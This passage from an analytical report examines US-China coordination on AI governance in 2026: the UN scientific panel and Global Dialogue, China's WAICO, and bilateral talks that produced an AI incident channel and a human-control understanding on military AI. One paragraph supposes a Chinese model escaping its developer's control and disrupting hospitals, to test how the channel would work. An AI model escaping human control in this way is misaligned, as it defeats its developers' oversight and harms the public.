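Their appointment in February 2026 did go to a vote. The Assembly approved the list, which included two Americans, by 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). China voted in favour, as did Russia and America's allies in Europe and Asia.

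Besides voting, China's delegate urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. Capacity-building was the theme of China's own 2024 resolution, so Beijing was trying to steer the panel towards a subject on which it had already won wide support.

The panel's preliminary report, published just before the Geneva meeting that July, covered much more than capacity-building. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the panel's members found that AI agents were improving quickly at software tasks while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. They also estimated that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%.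 The co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence. The panel can therefore give the two governments a shared account of the risks, but it leaves them to decide how to respond.

### Geneva, July 2026

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was far broader than the Bletchley summit. It drew more than 3,000 people, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*.

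The American speaker was Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office. Tanner and colleagues describe the US presence as "working level" and say that Strickland emphasised adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty. The United States attended a forum that its officials had criticised, but sent no one who could negotiate much.

Jia Guide, China's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, wanted the UN to be the "main channel" and asked the meeting to focus on capacity-building, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). Jia also defined digital sovereignty as the right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides". He did not name the United States, but he was probably referring to American pressure on other countries to avoid Chinese technology, like the pressure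 Vice President JD Vance had applied in Paris.

As an ambassador, Jia outranked an adviser, but Jia was already posted in Geneva. Eleven days later, Xi Jinping opened China's own AI conference in Shanghai in person.

In consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups, such as companies and academics, put safety first, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). The governments' ranking favoured China's agenda. A government that campaigns on access to AI will find more allies among states at the UN than one that campaigns on catastrophic risk or one that wants the UN to leave AI alone.

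The Dialogue has a weak mandate. Governments use it to exchange experience and look for common approaches, and the co-chairs wrote up the Geneva discussion in a summary that neither the United States nor China had to endorse. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) argues that the process cannot impose binding constraints on either power and will be most useful to other countries, for example in making their technical rules compatible. The Dialogue's future is also uncertain, because its mandate covers only one more session, in New York in May 2027, while the panel has three years.

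According to Tanner and colleagues, the experts and officials whom Brookings convened later that month also expected little of substance from the General Assembly's autumn session unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific problems. One such problem was how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

### Should the UN govern AI?

In New Delhi, in the same month as the vote on the panel, Michael Kratsios, Strickland's superior at the White House, had "totally" rejected global governance of AI. That term exaggerates what the new UN bodies do, since the panel only publishes evidence and the Dialogue only hosts discussions. The objection makes more sense as a worry about what they might lead to. The advisory body wrote that a global mechanism to enforce "red lines" might eventually become essential, and suggested that the panel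 could commission research on when to create one. A government that never wants to face international inspectors has a reason to resist early, though nothing shows that this was why the United States voted no.

China bases its case for the UN on representation. Fu Cong called the UN "the most representative and most inclusive international forum" when presenting the 2024 resolution. The argument has force because the other initiatives left out many countries. It also serves Chinese interests, since developing countries form a majority in the General Assembly and no host can exclude China, as happened at the Seoul summit's leaders' session.

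Supporting the UN has required few concessions from Beijing so far, because none of these resolutions or bodies gives outsiders access to Chinese laboratories. Even the 2024 text was more modest than Fu's description, since it supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, not in governing AI. China's votes are good evidence that it wants AI discussed at the UN, but they do not show that it would accept rules made there.

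### China's new organisation

China has also been building an organisation outside the UN. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement at the Shanghai conference of 17 to 20 July 2026. According to Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), WAICO will be headquartered in Shanghai and will help developing countries build, use and govern AI. Its principles include respect for sovereignty and the UN Charter, and any country may join.

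The same statement presents WAICO as a complement to the UN. It supports the UN's central role, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, and calls on countries to carry out the Chinese-led resolution of 2024. Guterres attended the conference. As an organisation with members and a headquarters, WAICO could also run training programmes, which a two-day dialogue cannot.

Others see the organisation as a competitor to the UN. Tanner and colleagues write that China has ambitions to build an "alternative institutional structure" for AI governance. Xi appeared in Shanghai soon after an ambassador had spoken for China in Geneva, which suggests that Beijing is putting more political effort into its own organisation than into the UN. China would probably also have more control over the agenda of an organisation it proposed and hosts than it has at the UN.

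For now, WAICO looks too small to replace any existing body. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that it had no Western members and few African ones, and described it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. The shortage of African members is awkward for an organisation meant to help countries that other initiatives have left out. The participants also thought China had done more to build capacity abroad by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

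The Shanghai statement says that AI must always remain under human control, asks leading companies to develop frontier models prudently, and proposes global mechanisms for managing crises in which terrorists or criminals misuse AI. These safety passages go well beyond the New Delhi declaration, which the United States and China both endorsed. But they appear in the conference chair's statement, while WAICO's stated purpose is mainly development.

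The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, the alliance on chip supply chains that India joined in February. It had 24 signatories by late June 2026, and some in the Brookings discussion feared that the two groups would reinforce the world's division into American and Chinese camps. The division is not yet strict, since Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and its president attended the opening of the Shanghai conference three weeks later. But China is not in Pax Silica and the United States is not in WAICO, so the two governments cannot use either group to negotiate with each other.

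## What the two governments agreed in direct talks

A summit declaration has to satisfy dozens of governments, so a weak one may reflect the size of the meeting more than relations between the United States and China. When the two meet alone, no other government can weaken the text, and they can raise subjects that neither wants to discuss in front of eighty other delegations. If they agree on more in direct talks, the weak declarations from Bletchley and New Delhi do not show that coordination is impossible, but if they agree on just as little, the obstacle is probably a disagreement between the two countries.

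### Geneva and the nuclear statement, 2024

The two governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the United States sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion drifted into politics and trade. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) adds that the Americans wanted to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese officials wanted Washington to lift its export controls. The United States rejected any "chips for safety" deal, and the talks made no meaningful progress.

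These are American accounts. Chinese officials may have found it odd to discuss AI without discussing the chip controls, which affect Chinese developers more than any other US policy.

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping both declared that people, not AI, must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse the Seoul blueprint on military AI, which contained a broader version of the same idea. Xi therefore accepted in direct talks with Biden something close to what China had declined to endorse alongside other countries, although this clause may not have been why China declined.

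MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his restraint depend on the other's. Each thought it sensible to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons regardless of what the other did, so the two sides only had to negotiate the timing and setting of the announcement. On that reading, the statement records a shared position, and neither government changed its conduct to reach it.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit, May 2026

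According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the talks restarted because of a new AI model. On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and that it would not release the model publicly. It let selected organisations use Mythos to secure their own systems. By July, 150 organisations in 15 countries had access. None were Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive had refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

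Each government now had a reason to worry about the other's models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI against American banks, and Singer expected Chinese models to reach similar capabilities soon.

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On the American side, Bessent was vaguer, saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. But *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, noted the following week that the United States had issued no statement to match China's.

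The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said chips were not on the agenda this time. Trump told reporters that when cyberattacks came up, Xi responded by talking about American attacks on China. Trump added, "what they do, we do too". Any arrangement for the two governments to warn each other about AI-enabled attacks would therefore have to work even though they already break into each other's networks.

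### Washington, September 2026

The first AI session took place as part of a round of trade negotiations on the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China's commerce ministry described it as the first dialogue on AI under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiations were an odd setting for discussing AI, given that trade had derailed the Geneva talks. At the session, the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

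At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue the dialogue and should work together to prevent the misuse of AI. Trump replied that AI concerned the future of humanity and that they should keep talking, according to the Chinese account in Xinhua's *Xi Jinping holds talks with US President Trump* (2026).

The governments then announced the results separately. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements:

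| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Communication channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts differ only in the name of the technology and, slightly, the date. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese text did not adopt it. Neither text defines an incident, which matters more than this cosmetic difference in naming. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side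 would tell the other.

Suppose a Chinese model escapes its developer's control and disrupts American hospitals. Beijing would have a strong reason to call Washington, which might otherwise mistake the accident for an attack. But if the developer catches the model before it leaves the laboratory, warning Washington would reveal a weakness, and perhaps a secret capability, with no immediate benefit. A channel without rules could therefore work for the accident but probably not for the near miss.

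Yuyuan Tantian's *What will the US and China discuss in November's AI dialogue?*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, argued that the channel could not remain a verbal promise. It said the two sides would have to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what would happen if one side failed to report. A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told the account that time had been very short in September and that the governments planned to discuss specific problems in November.

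It is unclear whether the next session took place. On 24 November, an opinion article by Gilad Abiri in Caixin, *US-China AI dialogue: what should they discuss next?* (2026), still described it as set for that month, and neither government appears to have announced that it was held. The two countries were also still establishing the channel, according to a speech by Bessent that the Russian state agency Sputnik reported on 11 November in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). There is no public account of who will staff the channel, and no sign that either government has used it.

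### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Bessent described the understanding both as a rule that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and as a narrower rule that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. An air-defence system that fires at incoming missiles by itself would break the broader rule but perhaps not the narrower one. Being "involved" could also mean anything from choosing each target to approving a long list of them at once. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side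 had explained how the understanding would work.

Beijing does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's claim. In the official Chinese account, *Xi Jinping meets US President Trump* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi urges the two countries to communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Bessent's claim is plausible, because China told the A Coruña summit in February that weapons must always remain under human control. Still, Xi could have repeated this long-standing position in Shenzhen without agreeing to anything new, and so far only one American official has reported the understanding.

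Trump gave yet another account, telling reporters on 20 November that he and Xi had agreed to develop AI safety rules jointly, according to Sputnik's *Trump says he and Xi agreed on common AI safety measures* (2026). A day earlier, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) had reported his warning in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. The remarks are compatible if Trump accepts bilateral rules but not global ones. He gave no details of the joint rules.

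On the Monday of the same week, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power. In the CNBC interview, Bessent defended the American lead as the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models, and said that competition would not affect the military understanding. That is reasonable, since two countries can compete over chips and still agree that a human should authorise an attack. It also suggests that neither country gave up much to reach the understanding. As at Bletchley, the US tightened its chip controls shortly before the two governments met, and the meeting did not loosen them.

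### Did they agree on more alone?

Both governments took part in all of these talks, so only the other four questions are useful here. The Geneva talks produced no agreement to assess.

| Agreement | Did both endorse the same text? | What it required | Could either side check? | Known change in conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear statement (November 2024) | Both leaders affirmed it | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | No | None |
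| Beijing (May 2026) | No, China announced it and US officials described it loosely | Holding talks on AI | Yes, each would know if they met | A session in September |
| Washington (September 2026) | Nearly, in separate announcements | Another session and an incident channel | Yes for the meeting and channel, no for unreported incidents | Work on the channel |
| Shenzhen (November 2026) | Not publicly, only the US described it | Human involvement in at least major military operations | No | None |

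The direct talks produced more specific commitments than the summit declarations that both governments signed. In Washington the two governments set a month for their next meeting and agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Seven months earlier, both had stayed out of the A Coruña declaration, which asked states to consider crisis-communication arrangements. They were apparently willing to make such an arrangement with each other, though the channel is for AI incidents in general and not specifically for the military.

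The United States and China can check each other's compliance only with commitments about the talks themselves. No agreement lets either government see how the other tests its AI models or whether a human controls its weapons. Neither is known to have changed how it develops or regulates AI because of the talks.

### What the talks should aim for

MacCarthy and Schonander think expectations should stay low. They want experts from both governments to meet regularly and compare how they assess and reduce a few risks, such as cyberattacks, help with building weapons and failures in critical infrastructure. The two sides would not trade concessions. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep chip controls and Chinese access to American models out of the talks. They also would not press China to restrict its open-source models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry.

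Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls a similar approach "parallel" action, in which each country adopts safety measures for its own reasons and keeps the other informed. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, has more ambitious goals, including agreements that would put "some constraints" on China's AI development and "modest constraints" on American capabilities while the United States keeps tightening its chip controls. The analyst Paul Triolo has proposed a mechanism for managing crises, with agreed red lines on matters such as AI-enabled cyber operations and model theft.

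Much depends on whether a safety measure puts the country that adopts it at a disadvantage. Parallel action should work well for checking whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, because the check protects the country that does it, whatever its rival does. But a government that fears losing the race may delay a powerful model only if the other side delays too, and MacCarthy and Schonander would postpone talks about such delays until the two countries trust each other more. McGuire at least addresses the problem, but limits on capabilities would need some form of inspection, and it is hard to see why Beijing would accept them while Washington cuts off its supply of chips.

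Singer suggests that technical exchange start with how to test models for extreme risks, including how to organise the "red teams" that try to make a model misbehave. But Singer would not let either side explain how it gets models to reveal sensitive data, or share specialised biological knowledge that could increase the danger. Abiri argues in Caixin that incident reports help only after something has gone wrong, so the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

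After the September summit, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the United States was committed to dialogue but that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. This extends his earlier objection to the UN's role. His position leaves plenty of room for technical exchange, and arguably even for McGuire's constraints, which would bind only two countries. It fits less well with Yuyuan Tantian's suggestion that the discussions should let more countries be heard.

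### Where the agreements came from

None of the available accounts traces these agreements to a summit declaration or a UN process. Such a link would have made the weakness of the summit and UN texts matter less. MacCarthy and Schonander credit Mythos. Singer also points to China's growing investment in safety, including a Shanghai laboratory's tests for extreme risks. An Anthropic co-founder found the results of those tests similar to Anthropic's own. ChinaTechNews reports that the Washington agreement followed weeks of calls for stricter regulation from prominent people in technology and politics.

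The agreement resembles earlier UN and summit proposals in some ways. The UN advisory body had recommended in 2024 that governments share information about serious AI incidents, and the A Coruña text had proposed crisis communication. But the idea of a hotline between rivals is much older, and Berkowitz notes that some people compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone". Officials may also have learned something about each other at Bletchley or Seoul that made the later talks easier, though nobody involved has publicly said so.
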